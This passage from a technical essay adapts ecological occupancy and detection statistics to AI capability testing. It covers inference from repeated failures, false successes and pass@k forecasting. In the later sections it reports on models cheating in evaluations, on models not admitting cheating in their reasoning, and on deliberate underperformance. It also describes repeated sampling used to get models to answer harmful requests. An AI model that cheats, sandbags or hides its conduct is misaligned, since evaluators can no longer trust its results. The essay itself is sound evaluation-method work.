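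Winkler and colleagues describe a medical case with the same problem. In a screening programme for genetic disorders, the newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. With their best estimate of that rate, the chance was 5.3%. The supposedly conservative upper bound therefore understated her risk by almost two-thirds.

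### How many visits make a species absent

Ecologists have long had to decide when to stop looking for a species. In *Inferring the absence of a species*, Kéry (2002) used 645 visits to 87 sites to estimate how often a visitor would find each of three European snakes where it was present. In small populations, a single visit found the asp viper 23% of the time, the grass snake 11% and the smooth snake 9%. He concluded that a surveyor needs 12 unsuccessful visits to assume with 95% probability that asp vipers are absent, 26 for grass snakes and 34 for smooth snakes.

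He assumed small populations because they are the hardest to find. In large populations, one visit found vipers 70% of the time, so 3 visits would be enough instead of 12. Evaluators who do not know how often an able model would succeed at a task must similarly choose a success rate to assume.

These visit counts depend only on the detection probability. If a small viper population is present, 12 visits would miss it about 4% of the time. The probability that vipers are present after 12 visits that find none also depends on how common they are at comparable sites. If they lived at 80% of those sites, it would be 15%. Wintle, Walshe and colleagues (2012), in *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect*, call confusing these two probabilities the inverse fallacy, and cite several published surveys in which it appears.

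Rearranging the updating formula gives the number of failures needed for a chosen level of confidence. If a species lives at 10% of sites and a visit to an occupied site finds it 30% of the time, a surveyor needs seven visits without finding it to be 99% sure that it is absent. Starting from a supposedly neutral 50% chance that it is present raises that to 13. By the same calculation, 9 night-time searches for an Australian tree frog at the best sites would give the same 95% confidence as 18 nights of automatic sound recording.

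The same calculation works for a model. Starting from ψ = 0.3, the probability that the model can do the task falls below 5% after 4 straight failures if p is 0.5, 10 if p is 0.2, and 104 if p is 0.02.

Statistics can't determine how much certainty is enough. Wintle and colleagues treat that as a social and political judgement about how bad it would be to wrongly declare a species absent. Kaur shows how to calculate the required certainty. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds that the model is unsafe should be no higher than 1 to 100 at release. Starting from ψ = 0.3, reaching those odds takes 17 failures if p is 0.2 and nearly 190 if p is 0.02.

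### When a hundred failures count as one

All these calculations multiply the chances that separate attempts fail, which is correct only if the attempts are independent. But attempts at one task usually share a prompt, a budget and a set of tools, and a problem with any of these can make every attempt fail.

All 16 of the h1 agent's runs on Erdős #125 ended in a tool timeout. Sixteen independent failures would put the upper bound on its success rate at 17%, but these runs were in effect a single observation that the tool didn't work.

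Even a small chance that a fault in the set-up makes success impossible limits what repeated failure can show. If that chance is 10%, the probability that an able model fails every attempt is at least 10%, however many attempts the evaluator makes. It can never fall below the 5% needed for an upper bound. The probability that the model is able would also level off. With ψ = 0.3 and p = 0.5, it would be 5% after five failures instead of 1.3%, and would never drop below 4%.

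Repeated failures with one prompt can mislead an evaluator about how the model would do with other prompts. A hundred failures with one prompt put the model's success rate with that prompt below 3%. But suppose that one prompt in five would lead the model to succeed half the time, and the rest never would. An evaluator who picked a single prompt at random would have an 80% chance of picking a useless one and seeing a hundred failures. If she had used a different prompt for each attempt, the chance of a hundred failures would have been about 3 in 100,000.

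Repeated failures also support a narrower claim when every attempt has the same budget. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, no earlier model had completed it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed. Every attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit, so GPT-5.5's failures are weak evidence about what it could have done with a larger budget. The newer Mythos version's success also shows why evaluators should start a new count for each version of a model.

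Kaur uses a standard correction for attempts that tend to succeed or fail together. It relies on a correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 if the attempts are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome. Applied to n attempts at one task, it gives an effective number of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.1, a hundred attempts are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of attempts is worth more than ten. With ρ = 1, a hundred attempts are worth only one. Kaur calls the correction a rough approximation and prefers a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. Either way, an evaluator can't measure ρ from a record that contains only failures, because the outcomes never vary, so she has to estimate it from other tasks or assume a value.

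In adaptive testing, an expert might send a model a hundred messages, adjusting each one based on the last answer. Kaur counts this as one attempt. A second attempt starts from the beginning, with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over.

Evaluators of long tasks sometimes start the model at several milestones along the way, because complete successes are rare. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2024 with a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", and two early Gemini models each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses forty such failures to calculate how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. The result is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to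 the start, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has already passed.

Both answers hold only if the model's chance at each milestone stays within the limit measured in the test, whatever happened earlier. That would not be true if a hidden common cause affected several milestones. Suppose some condition, present in 10% of campaigns, makes the model succeed at everything, and without it the model fails at everything. Its success rate at each of two milestones would be 10%. Multiplying those rates would give a 1% chance of passing both, but the real chance would be 10%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that if the milestones can depend on one another in any way, testing them separately has no advantage over testing the whole task. The forty failures would then put the chance of one clean run through all four milestones below about 9%, compared with about 1 in 17,000 if the milestones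 are independent.

Varying the prompts, tools and budgets makes a shared fault less likely. Evaluators can also run a positive control by giving the same test to a reference model known to have the capability. If the reference model fails too, the fault is probably in the test. If it succeeds, its success rate gives an estimate of p, though this will be too high for a model that deliberately underperforms. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often they succeed. Evaluators can also estimate p with occupancy models, which use results from many tasks.

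The failed attempts will still share some causes that nobody has thought to vary. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. These include the assumption that testers drew out the model's full capabilities. Without that justification, they argue, developers should not use evaluations to claim that a system is safe.

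## Estimating the share of tasks a model can do with an occupancy model

An evaluator who has seen a model only fail at a task has to assume how often a model able to do the task would succeed. With results from many tasks, she can estimate this rate instead, because the tasks the model has solved also show how often it fails at things it can do. She can then estimate how many of the unsolved tasks are within its ability. Ecologists have used occupancy models for this kind of estimate since 2002. No published study appears to have applied one to AI capability tests, so its use here is an adaptation, and it fits badly in places.

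### Toads in Maryland

MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, tried the method on records from volunteers who listened for frogs and toads at Maryland wetlands for three minutes after sundown on each visit. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of the 29 sites analyzed, or 34%. They visited each site about nine times on average, but some only twice, and a toad does not call every night. Allowing for missed toads, MacKenzie and colleagues estimated that the species lived at 49% of the sites. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of 13 percentage points and a 95% range of about 24% to 74%.

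The correction was much smaller for the spring peeper, a small frog that the volunteers heard at 83% of sites. The estimate was only 85%, because repeated visits would probably have found peepers almost everywhere they lived.

For an AI test, sites become tasks, visits become attempts, and the presence of toads becomes the model's ability to do the task. The two numbers to estimate are the share of tasks the model can do, ψ, and the detection probability, p.

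### The probability of each record

Write 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so that 01010 means a model succeeded on its second and fourth attempts. The probability of that record is

ψ × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p)

The first factor, ψ, is the probability that the model can do the task. The formula has no term for the case where the model can't do it, because a real success rules that out. Each of the two successes contributes a factor of p, and each of the three failures contributes a factor of 1 − p.

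A task with five failures has the record 00000, and its probability is

ψ(1 − p)^5 + (1 − ψ)

The first term is the probability that the model can do the task but failed five times. The second is the probability that it can't do the task, in which case it was certain to fail.

The likelihood is the probability of the whole set of results for a given ψ and p, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of all the tasks' records. Fitting the model means finding the ψ and p that maximize the likelihood. Tasks can have different numbers of attempts, since a missing attempt only leaves out one factor. A task with no attempts doesn't change the likelihood, so the fitted ψ applies to it only if the evaluator avoided selective testing.

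### A hundred tasks, five attempts each

Suppose an evaluator gives a model five attempts at each of 100 tasks. It solves 40 tasks at least once, with 80 successes in all. If p is the same for every task the model can do, those two totals are enough to fit the model. In a 2014 paper, Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues, in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*, give equations that here become

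p / [1 − (1 − p)^5] = 80 / (5 × 40) = 0.40

ψ = 0.40 / [1 − (1 − p)^5]

The 0.40 in the first equation is the success rate on the 40 solved tasks. It is higher than p because it leaves out tasks the model could do but failed on all five attempts. The 0.40 in the second equation is the share of tasks solved, and the two are equal only by coincidence. Solving the first equation by trial and error gives a p of about 0.36. The model then has about a 0.89 chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts on a task it can do. Dividing 0.40 by 0.89 gives about 0.45 as the share of tasks the model can do.

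The model can therefore do an estimated 45 of the 100 tasks, including 5 of the 60 it never solved. Each of those 60 has about an 8% chance of being within its ability. The updating formula for repeated failures gives the same probability with these values of ψ and p, but now the evaluator has estimated both from her results.

She can also check whether the fit describes the results well. Suppose the 80 successes fell as follows:

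| Successes in five attempts | Tasks in the test | Tasks expected from the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 14 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 15 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 |

The match is very close because the example is invented. In a real test, many more tasks might have five successes than the fit predicts, which would suggest that p varies between tasks.

The uncertainty depends on which tasks the estimate covers. For these 100 tasks alone, a 95% interval for the number the model can do is about 41 to 51. If the evaluator drew them at random from a much larger list, the interval for the share of that list is wider, about 34% to 56%, because another random 100 might contain more or fewer tasks the model can do.

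The size of the correction depends on how often the model repeated its successes. The next table keeps the 40 solved tasks and changes only the total number of successes:

| Total successes | Estimated p | Chance of at least one success in five | Estimated share able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 44 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

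If the model solves 40 of the 100 tasks with 120 successes in total, it has solved most of the 40 several times, so it probably can't do many of the other 60. If it has only 44 successes, it has solved nearly all of the 40 just once. The fitted estimate is then that the model can do all 100 tasks and failed the other 60 by chance.

That last estimate is unreliable. MacKenzie and colleagues advise caution when the estimate is very close to 1, p is below 0.15 and there were fewer than seven visits. In their simulations, the method worked reasonably well with at least five visits and a p of at least 0.3. With two visits, p had to be at least 0.5.

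The correction can be accurate even with few visits when its assumptions hold. In *Occupancy models in R*, Nicvert (2026) simulated about three visits to each of 100 sites, 73 of which had the species. The species turned up during visits to 51 sites, and the model estimated that 74% of sites had it.

Guillera-Arroita and colleagues report that, for a fixed budget, surveys usually do best with enough visits to have a roughly 85% to 95% chance of finding the species where it is present. That means five or six attempts per task if p is 0.36, but about 18 to 28 if p is 0.1. If the budget doesn't cover that many attempts on every task, an evaluator can make repeated attempts on only some of them, as MacKenzie and colleagues suggest. She then applies the p from those tasks to the ones she tried once. This works only if the two groups are alike, so she should pick the repeated tasks at random.

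Trying each task only once gives an estimate of ψ multiplied by p, but not of either one separately. A model that succeeds on 24% of single attempts might be able to do 40% of the tasks and succeed on 60% of its tries at those, or be able to do 80% and succeed on 30%. The UK AI Security Institute draws a similar distinction between a model's reach and its reliability.

### Changing models and linked attempts

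The method assumes that a model's ability to do a task does not change during the test. MacKenzie and colleagues faced a similar problem with toads, which call only in season, so they used only visits between the dates when volunteers first and last heard the species. In an AI test, the developer might update the model halfway through, or an agent might keep notes from one attempt and use them in the next. An early failure and a later success would then come from, in effect, two different systems. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the model version and clearing its memory between attempts.

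An evaluator may want to measure how an AI model's abilities change from one version to the next. *Twenty years of dynamic occupancy models* (Kelleher, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of the occupancy model for species that spread or die out between surveys. The extension adds the probability that an empty site gains the species and the probability that an occupied site loses it. For two versions of an AI model, these would be the chances of gaining and losing the ability to do a task. If the old version could do 45% of tasks, and the new one gains 20% of the rest and loses 2% of what the old one could do, the new version can do 0.45 × 0.98 + 0.55 × 0.20, or about 55%, of tasks. The extension needs repeated attempts with both versions. Kelleher and colleagues reviewed 92 articles that used dynamic occupancy models and found that few evaluated how well the occupancy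 model performed.

The method also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent. Suppose a model can do 60 of 100 tasks, but all five attempts at a task use the same prompt, which works for only 40 of the 60. The model succeeds every time on those 40 and always fails on the other 20. Because all five attempts at a task have the same result, the fit overestimates how sensitive the test is. It gives a p of 1 and a share able of 0.40, so it makes no correction, even though the test missed a third of the tasks the model can do.

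When tasks are linked, the estimated share may still be right on average, but the interval around it will be too narrow. If one insight would solve seven tasks on a list, as Bloom thinks possible for seven of the Erdős conjectures, the evaluator learns little more from those seven results than from one. MacKenzie and colleagues measure uncertainty with a bootstrap, in which they repeatedly draw sites at random from the data, with repeats allowed, and refit the model. For linked tasks, an evaluator could draw whole groups rather than single tasks.

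### Twenty tasks that hardly show up

The most troublesome assumption is that p is the same for every task the model can do, or varies only in ways the evaluator has included. She can include only causes she has recorded. MacKenzie and colleagues let the chance of hearing a frog depend on air temperature, which greatly improved the fit for peepers, and an evaluator could similarly let p depend on the token budget or on features of the task.

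Suppose the earlier model, which can do 45 of 100 tasks with a p of 0.36, can also do 20 of the remaining 55, but succeeds on only 2% of its attempts at them. With five attempts, its chance of solving any one of the 20 is just under 10%, so on average they add only about 2 solved tasks and 2 successes. The evaluator now sees 42 solved tasks and 82 successes, and the fit gives 0.48 as the share of tasks the model can do, although the true share is 0.65.

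Luck alone commonly changes the number of solved tasks by about 2, so the evaluator could barely tell from the results whether there were no hidden tasks, 20, or all 55. Fifty attempts at each task would uncover about 13 of the 20, but would require ten times as many attempts in total. When many success rates are this small, the evaluator needs methods designed for rare successes.

Defining ability more strictly also helps. If a model must succeed on at least 10% of tries to count as able, the 20 tasks are no longer within its ability and the true share is 0.45 again. The estimate would still wrongly include the two of them it happened to solve, but that is a much smaller error. This definition would not suit dangerous tasks, though.

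A more flexible model could let p vary from task to task without explaining why. The evaluator would then have to choose a distribution for p, and the estimate can depend heavily on that choice. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed this for a closely related model that ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from repeated trapping. Several reasonable assumptions about how the chance of capture varies between animals can predict practically the same data but imply very different population sizes. Even a very large sample may not show which assumption is right.

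A later paper by the same statistician has a clear numerical example. In *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004), researchers trap animals five times and catch 100 of them at least once. The table compares two standard curves for how the chance of capture varies:

| | Caught once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times | Never caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
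| Logit-normal curve | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 83 |
| Beta curve | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.6 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 156 |

The two curves give almost the same numbers of captured animals, but the second implies nearly twice as many uncaught ones because it gives more animals a chance of capture close to zero. If the captured animals were 100 solved tasks on a list of 300, the first curve would put the share of tasks the model can do at 61% and the second at 85%.

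Setting a minimum chance of capture doesn't fully solve the problem. In another of Link's examples, every animal has at least a 5% chance of turning up in six rounds of trapping. Two curves predict exactly the same data for the animals caught, but one implies 15 missing animals for every 100 caught and the other implies 22.

Statisticians have since narrowed the problem. *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006) gives a criterion for when the data are enough to determine the answer within one family of curves. But *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes* (Mao, 2008) recounts Link's finding that different families still give different answers, and an evaluator rarely has a good reason to prefer one family.

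Royle (2006) showed in *Site occupancy models with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that occupancy models can have the same problem. Their advantage is that the total number of sites is known. A model that has solved 42 of 100 tasks can do at most 58 others, whereas a population of unseen animals could be almost any size. The possible error is therefore small on a short list with most tasks solved, but when the model has solved very little, the choice of curve can affect the estimate more than anything in the data. The evaluator should fit several plausible curves and report the range of estimates.

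### Whether to correct at all

Some ecologists doubt that the correction is worth making. *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models* (Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly, 2013) grew out of a study of birds in patches of Australian woodland surrounded by pine plantations. Observers visited every patch twice in each survey, and reviewers told the researchers to analyse the records with an occupancy model. The estimates were hard to believe. For the yellow-rumped thornbill, a small songbird that observers seldom found, the estimated chance that a patch was occupied swung between zero and 100%.

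Welsh and colleagues concluded that such estimates are unstable when detections are few, and are highly variable even when every assumption holds. Their main objection is that p depends on abundance, since a patch with twenty thornbills is noisier than a patch with one. Researchers can't include abundance in the model because they don't know it, and if they could count every bird, they wouldn't need a correction.

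Welsh and colleagues then simulated woodland in which 40% of patches had the species whatever the age of the surrounding pines, but detection became easier as the pines grew. Both the corrected and uncorrected estimates wrongly showed the species spreading over time, by similar amounts. In real data, nobody could tell which estimate was closer to the truth. They therefore argued that correcting for missed detections can mislead as much as ignoring them, and that ignoring them is sometimes better.

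Guillera-Arroita and colleagues, who include the lead author of the 2002 paper, replied that this result came from an extreme case. In two of its five groups of patches, more than a fifth of the occupied patches had a detection probability below 5%, while about as many had one above 61%. They repeated the simulation and added others. The table gives the mean squared error, which combines an estimate's bias with its random scatter, for 55 sites with two visits each:

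| Sites with the species | Detection probability | Error with correction | Error without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% to 64% | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| 80% | 14% to 27% | 0.075 | 0.271 |
| 40% | Extreme variation, as in Welsh and colleagues | 0.028 | 0.032 |
| 80% | Substantial but less extreme variation | 0.029 | 0.068 |

The first row supports Welsh and colleagues, since the correction nearly triples the error. But a researcher can't know that the first row describes her sites. In both the first and second rows, two visits would find the species at about 30% of sites, so without estimating p, she can't tell whether it actually occupies 40% or 80% of them.

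More data also improved the corrected estimates more than the uncorrected ones. With 165 sites instead of 55, the corrected error in the second row fell from 0.075 to 0.043, while the uncorrected error fell only from 0.271 to 0.268. Visiting more sites makes an uncorrected estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the truth. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues also found a probable software fault. In 120 of 5,000 simulated surveys, Welsh and colleagues had estimated zero occupancy at every site even though the species had been detected, which a correct fit can't produce.

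The reply makes a good case against leaving out the correction as a general policy, but it does not rebut the argument that data alone can't reveal every kind of variation in p. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues accept that the basic model is biased when it ignores such variation, and they recommend better surveys and more flexible models. They add that the problem is smaller when few sites have detection probabilities near zero.

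AI evaluators can learn from both sides. Tasks differ in how many routes lead to a solution and how easily the model finds one, much as sites differ in how many birds they hold. Nobody can observe these differences directly, so the objection about abundance also applies to tasks. An evaluator should therefore publish both the share of tasks solved and the corrected estimate, along with the number of successes on each task, so that readers can try other assumptions.

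The corrected figure isn't a safe upper limit either. If all the successes are real, ignoring variation in p usually makes the correction too small. In the example with 20 hidden tasks, the model solved 42% of the list, the corrected estimate was 48%, and the true share was 65%. The correction closed only about a quarter of the gap, so a developer who cited 48% as the most the model could do would be 17 points too low.

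Evaluators have an advantage over ecologists because they can often run a short task a hundred times overnight, while Welsh and colleagues could make at most two visits to each patch. Evaluators can use these repeated runs to measure how much p varies on a random subset of tasks, instead of assuming a curve. This works less well for long tasks. At $300 per attempt, each further pass over the 68 Erdős conjectures would cost up to $20,400, and a model that solves two or three of them would still provide too few successes for a useful fit.

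If a new version of a model solves more tasks in five attempts than the old one, it may be able to do more tasks, or it may only have become more reliable on those the old version could already do. Fitting the occupancy model to each version separately helps to distinguish these cases, though a change in how p varies could still look like a change in ability.

### When a success is false

Everything so far assumes that a recorded success is real. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller, 2011) describes the error of recording a species at a site where it does not live. Ecologists long paid less attention to this error than to missing a species that is there. In an AI test, a success might be false because the grader accepted a wrong answer, the model had seen the answer in its training data, or the model cheated.

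A few such errors can raise the estimate substantially. In the original example, the model solved 40 tasks with 80 successes. Suppose the grader also wrongly passes one attempt at each of five tasks that the model can't do, which is 1% of the 500 attempts. The counts rise to 45 solved tasks and 85 successes, and the estimated share of tasks the model can do rises from 0.45 to 0.52. The five errors add seven tasks to the estimate because each one creates a task with a single success, which makes the model look less reliable. This increases the estimated number of tasks that the model can do but failed on every attempt.

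If the model has instead memorised leaked answers to those five tasks and passes all 25 attempts, the estimate rises only to 0.48. The repeated successes make the model look more reliable, which lowers the estimated number of other tasks it can do but failed on every attempt. Leaked answers are also harder to spot from the counts, because the results look the same as those for tasks the model can do perfectly.

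More attempts make this problem worse, even though they usually improve an estimate. If 1% of attempts at an impossible task produce a false success, about 5% of such tasks will look solved after five attempts, and 63% after a hundred. Under the basic model, one success proves ability, so the estimated share of tasks approaches 100% for any AI model as the number of attempts grows.

Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors*, extended the method to cover both kinds of error. The extension needs one more number, q, the chance that an attempt at a task beyond the model's ability gets a false success. The probability of a particular record with k successes in n attempts becomes

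ψp^k(1 − p)^(n − k) + (1 − ψ)q^k(1 − q)^(n − k)

The first term covers the case where the model can do the task, and the second covers the case where it can't and any successes are false. If q is zero, the second term is also zero for any task with a success, which leaves the original formula.

This extra number is hard to estimate from the results alone. Swapping the two groups of tasks doesn't change the formula's value, so a ψ of 0.45 with a p of 0.36 and a q of 0.01 fits exactly as well as a ψ of 0.55 with a p of 0.01 and a q of 0.36. The evaluator can rule out the second answer by assuming that real successes are more likely than false ones, much as Abubakari and colleagues do for species records.

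That assumption gives no way to distinguish false successes from rare real ones. Twenty tasks that the model solves on 2% of attempts produce the same results as twenty impossible tasks on which 2% of attempts are wrongly scored as successes. Yet the share of tasks the model can do is 20 percentage points higher in the first case. No analysis of the counts can distinguish these cases, so somebody has to look at the successes.

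### Checking the successes

Monchy (2025), in *Using informative priors to account for identifiability issues in occupancy models*, notes that models of this kind usually need a second source of data with no identification errors. If none exists, ecologists can use what they know about how often their equipment misidentifies a species. In simulations, doing so reduced the bias. An evaluator might similarly use a grader's error rate from an earlier test, if the tasks and models were similar enough.

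A checked subsample is better evidence, but a small one may not be enough. If the evaluator checks 30 of the 80 successes at random and finds none false, as many as six of the other 50 could still be false at the usual 95% confidence level. Five false successes were enough to raise the estimate by seven points. With only 80 successes, she would do better to read them all, or at least to confirm one real success for every task that counts as solved. She should start with the 14 tasks that have a single success, because finding that success false would change the task from solved to unsolved.

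Larger tests need a more selective approach. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (Haucke, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) presents one for wildlife photographs and sound recordings labelled by software. The method treats the software's score for each record as uncertain evidence that the species is there. An expert then reviews the records whose true labels would most reduce the uncertainty about where the species lives and how easy it is to detect, and the expert's answers replace the scores. The results were close to those from fully reviewed data, and the method needed substantially fewer reviews than untargeted methods to achieve them.

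An evaluator could do the same with an automated monitor that scores transcripts for signs of cheating. The statistical model would have to account for how she chose the transcripts to review. If she reads only the most suspicious ones and finds that half are false successes, it doesn't follow that half of all the successes are false.

This checking is necessary in practice because models cheat. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It counts a model as cheating if the model breaks the rules or goes outside the scope of the task to reach the goal by a route that the task should not allow. Every model it tested for this tried to cheat at least some of the time, and more capable models did not consistently try more or less often. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*,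 the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%.

These are attempts to cheat, and most of them may not produce false successes. The institute manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, and to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the results. But if one in fourteen of GPT-5.4's attempts to cheat had worked and gone unnoticed, about 1% of its runs would have been false successes, as in the example with the faulty grader.

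The institute's findings also show that some checks for cheating are too weak to use alone. Models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. The institute's automated monitor may also miss cases, so its counts are minimums. Reading transcripts by hand is slow, and cheating can still spoil an evaluation. The institute says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

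Evaluators also need a rule for handling attempts in which they catch the AI model cheating. Counting these attempts as failures lowers the estimate of p, although the AI model may never have tried the task honestly. Excluding them leaves fewer attempts, and if the AI model cheated every time, the task counts as untried. Evaluators can fit the occupancy model under both rules to see how much the choice affects the estimates.

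She can also measure false successes directly by adding tasks that she knows are impossible, since any success on those must be false. If 299 independent attempts at such tasks produce none, she can conclude with 95% confidence that q is below 1% for tasks of that kind. The rate may differ on ordinary tasks. A configuration error made one of the institute's own tasks impossible, and the model made unusually persistent attempts to cheat on it.

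## Forecasting successes that need thousands of tries

Sorting tasks into those a model can do and those it can't works badly when the model solves a task once in 10,000 tries, because the label depends on the threshold chosen. Neither label is much use to a mathematician or a regulator, who also needs to consider how many times somebody will try.

Evaluators can avoid labelling a problem solved or unsolved by estimating the chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes its results as an average success rate after k attempts because the more common term, "coverage", implies that each problem either is or isn't solved.

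### The chance of success in k attempts

If a model succeeds at a task with probability r on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − r)^k

For a task with a success rate of 1 in 10,000, pass@k is 1% after 100 attempts, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. For a list of tasks, pass@k is the average of the individual tasks' pass@k values.

An evaluator who has made at least k attempts at a task can calculate pass@k from her records. With s successes in n attempts, the estimate is

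1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The result is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain a success. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, pass@10 is 19%. But as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out, this formula doesn't work when k is larger than the number of recorded attempts. To forecast pass@10,000 from a hundred attempts per task, the evaluator has to assume something about how success rates vary between tasks.

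### Success rates that follow a beta distribution

The usual assumption is that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. The share of tasks with a rate near r is proportional to

r^(α − 1) × (1 − r)^(β − 1)

A small α puts many tasks close to zero, and a large β leaves few close to 1.

A task with rate r stays unsolved after k attempts with probability (1 − r)^k. Multiplying the curve by this only changes β to β + k, so the average over all tasks has a simple form. Writing B for the beta function, the total area under the curve for given α and β,

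Unsolved share after k attempts = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

This equals a product of k fractions:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each fraction is the proportion of unsolved tasks that remain unsolved after one more attempt. After j attempts, when j is large, the next fraction is about 1 − α/j. The product of the fractions for the first k attempts is the share of tasks still unsolved, which shrinks roughly as k^(−α), a power law.

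If α = 0.3 and β = 2, the unsolved share is about 1.17 × k^(−0.3) for large k. The model solves 13% of tasks on the first attempt, about 71% within 100 attempts and about 93% within 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the unsolved share.

The same curve gives forecasts for single tasks. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits one beta distribution to a model's results on 57 problems, then updates it for each problem. After s successes in n attempts, α becomes α + s and β becomes β + n − s. In the example, a task that the model has failed 100 times has a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 900 attempts. A task that it has failed 1,000 times has the same chance in the next 9,000. The zero-success bound limits how high a task's success rate could be, whereas this forecast also uses the spread of success rates across other tasks.

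Real results often have this shape. Schaeffer and colleagues examined records of Pythia, a family of small language models, attempting 128 competition mathematics problems. They also examined repeated attempts to get larger models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, to answer 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula for a single task predicts, but in most cases the average failure rate across all the problems or requests followed a power law.

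This happens because some tasks take many more attempts to solve than others. Suppose a list has equal numbers of tasks with success rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. After 30 attempts at each task, the model has solved 96% of the easiest group and 26% of the middle one. After 300, it has solved 95% of the middle group and 26% of the hardest. As the model finishes one group, it is still solving tasks in a harder one, so the average keeps rising slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears only if the density of success rates r is proportional to r^(b − 1) near zero, and for a beta distribution b equals the parameter α.

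Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, is an exception in their data that fits the explanation. Attackers got it to answer every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts. No group of requests had a very low success rate, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law. The long-run forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the tasks with the lowest success rates, which a small test measures worst.

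These forecasts assume that a task's success rate stays the same from one attempt to the next. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this with five separate sessions of 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. The rates varied little between sessions beyond what chance would produce. This supports treating reruns of a fixed prompt as independent, but the comparison would not reveal a fault present in every session. The formula also doesn't cover attempts that build on earlier ones.

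### When some tasks are impossible

A beta distribution implies that the model will eventually solve every task, since no task has a rate of exactly zero. Suppose instead that a quarter of the tasks are impossible for the model, and that success rates on the rest follow a beta distribution with α = 0.48 and β = 2.28. If an evaluator makes five attempts at each of 100 tasks, she should expect these results on average:

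| Successes in five attempts | No task impossible | A quarter impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| 1 | 16.5 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

She could not tell the two cases apart. Even with 1,000 tasks, the largest difference would be about seven tasks, and luck alone commonly changes these counts by more than that. But the forecasts differ widely:

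| Attempts per task | Solved if no task is impossible | Solved if a quarter are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 34% |
| 50 | 64% | 59% |
| 100 | 71% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 74% |

The two forecasts differ by 5 points at 50 attempts (ten times the number tested) and by 19 points at 10,000 (2,000 times). For a single task, after 100 failures, the chance of a success in the next 900 attempts is 50% in the first case and 21% in the second. An evaluator with only the five-attempt results should report both forecasts, and be much more confident about 50 attempts than about 10,000.

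A forecast made by extending a straight line through early results on a logarithmic plot can still be wrong. Kazdan and colleagues note that the unsolved share may be the sum of two power laws, one that starts large and shrinks quickly and one that starts small and shrinks slowly. Early results mostly reflect the large one, but the small one determines later results. A group of impossible tasks is the extreme case, because its contribution never shrinks.

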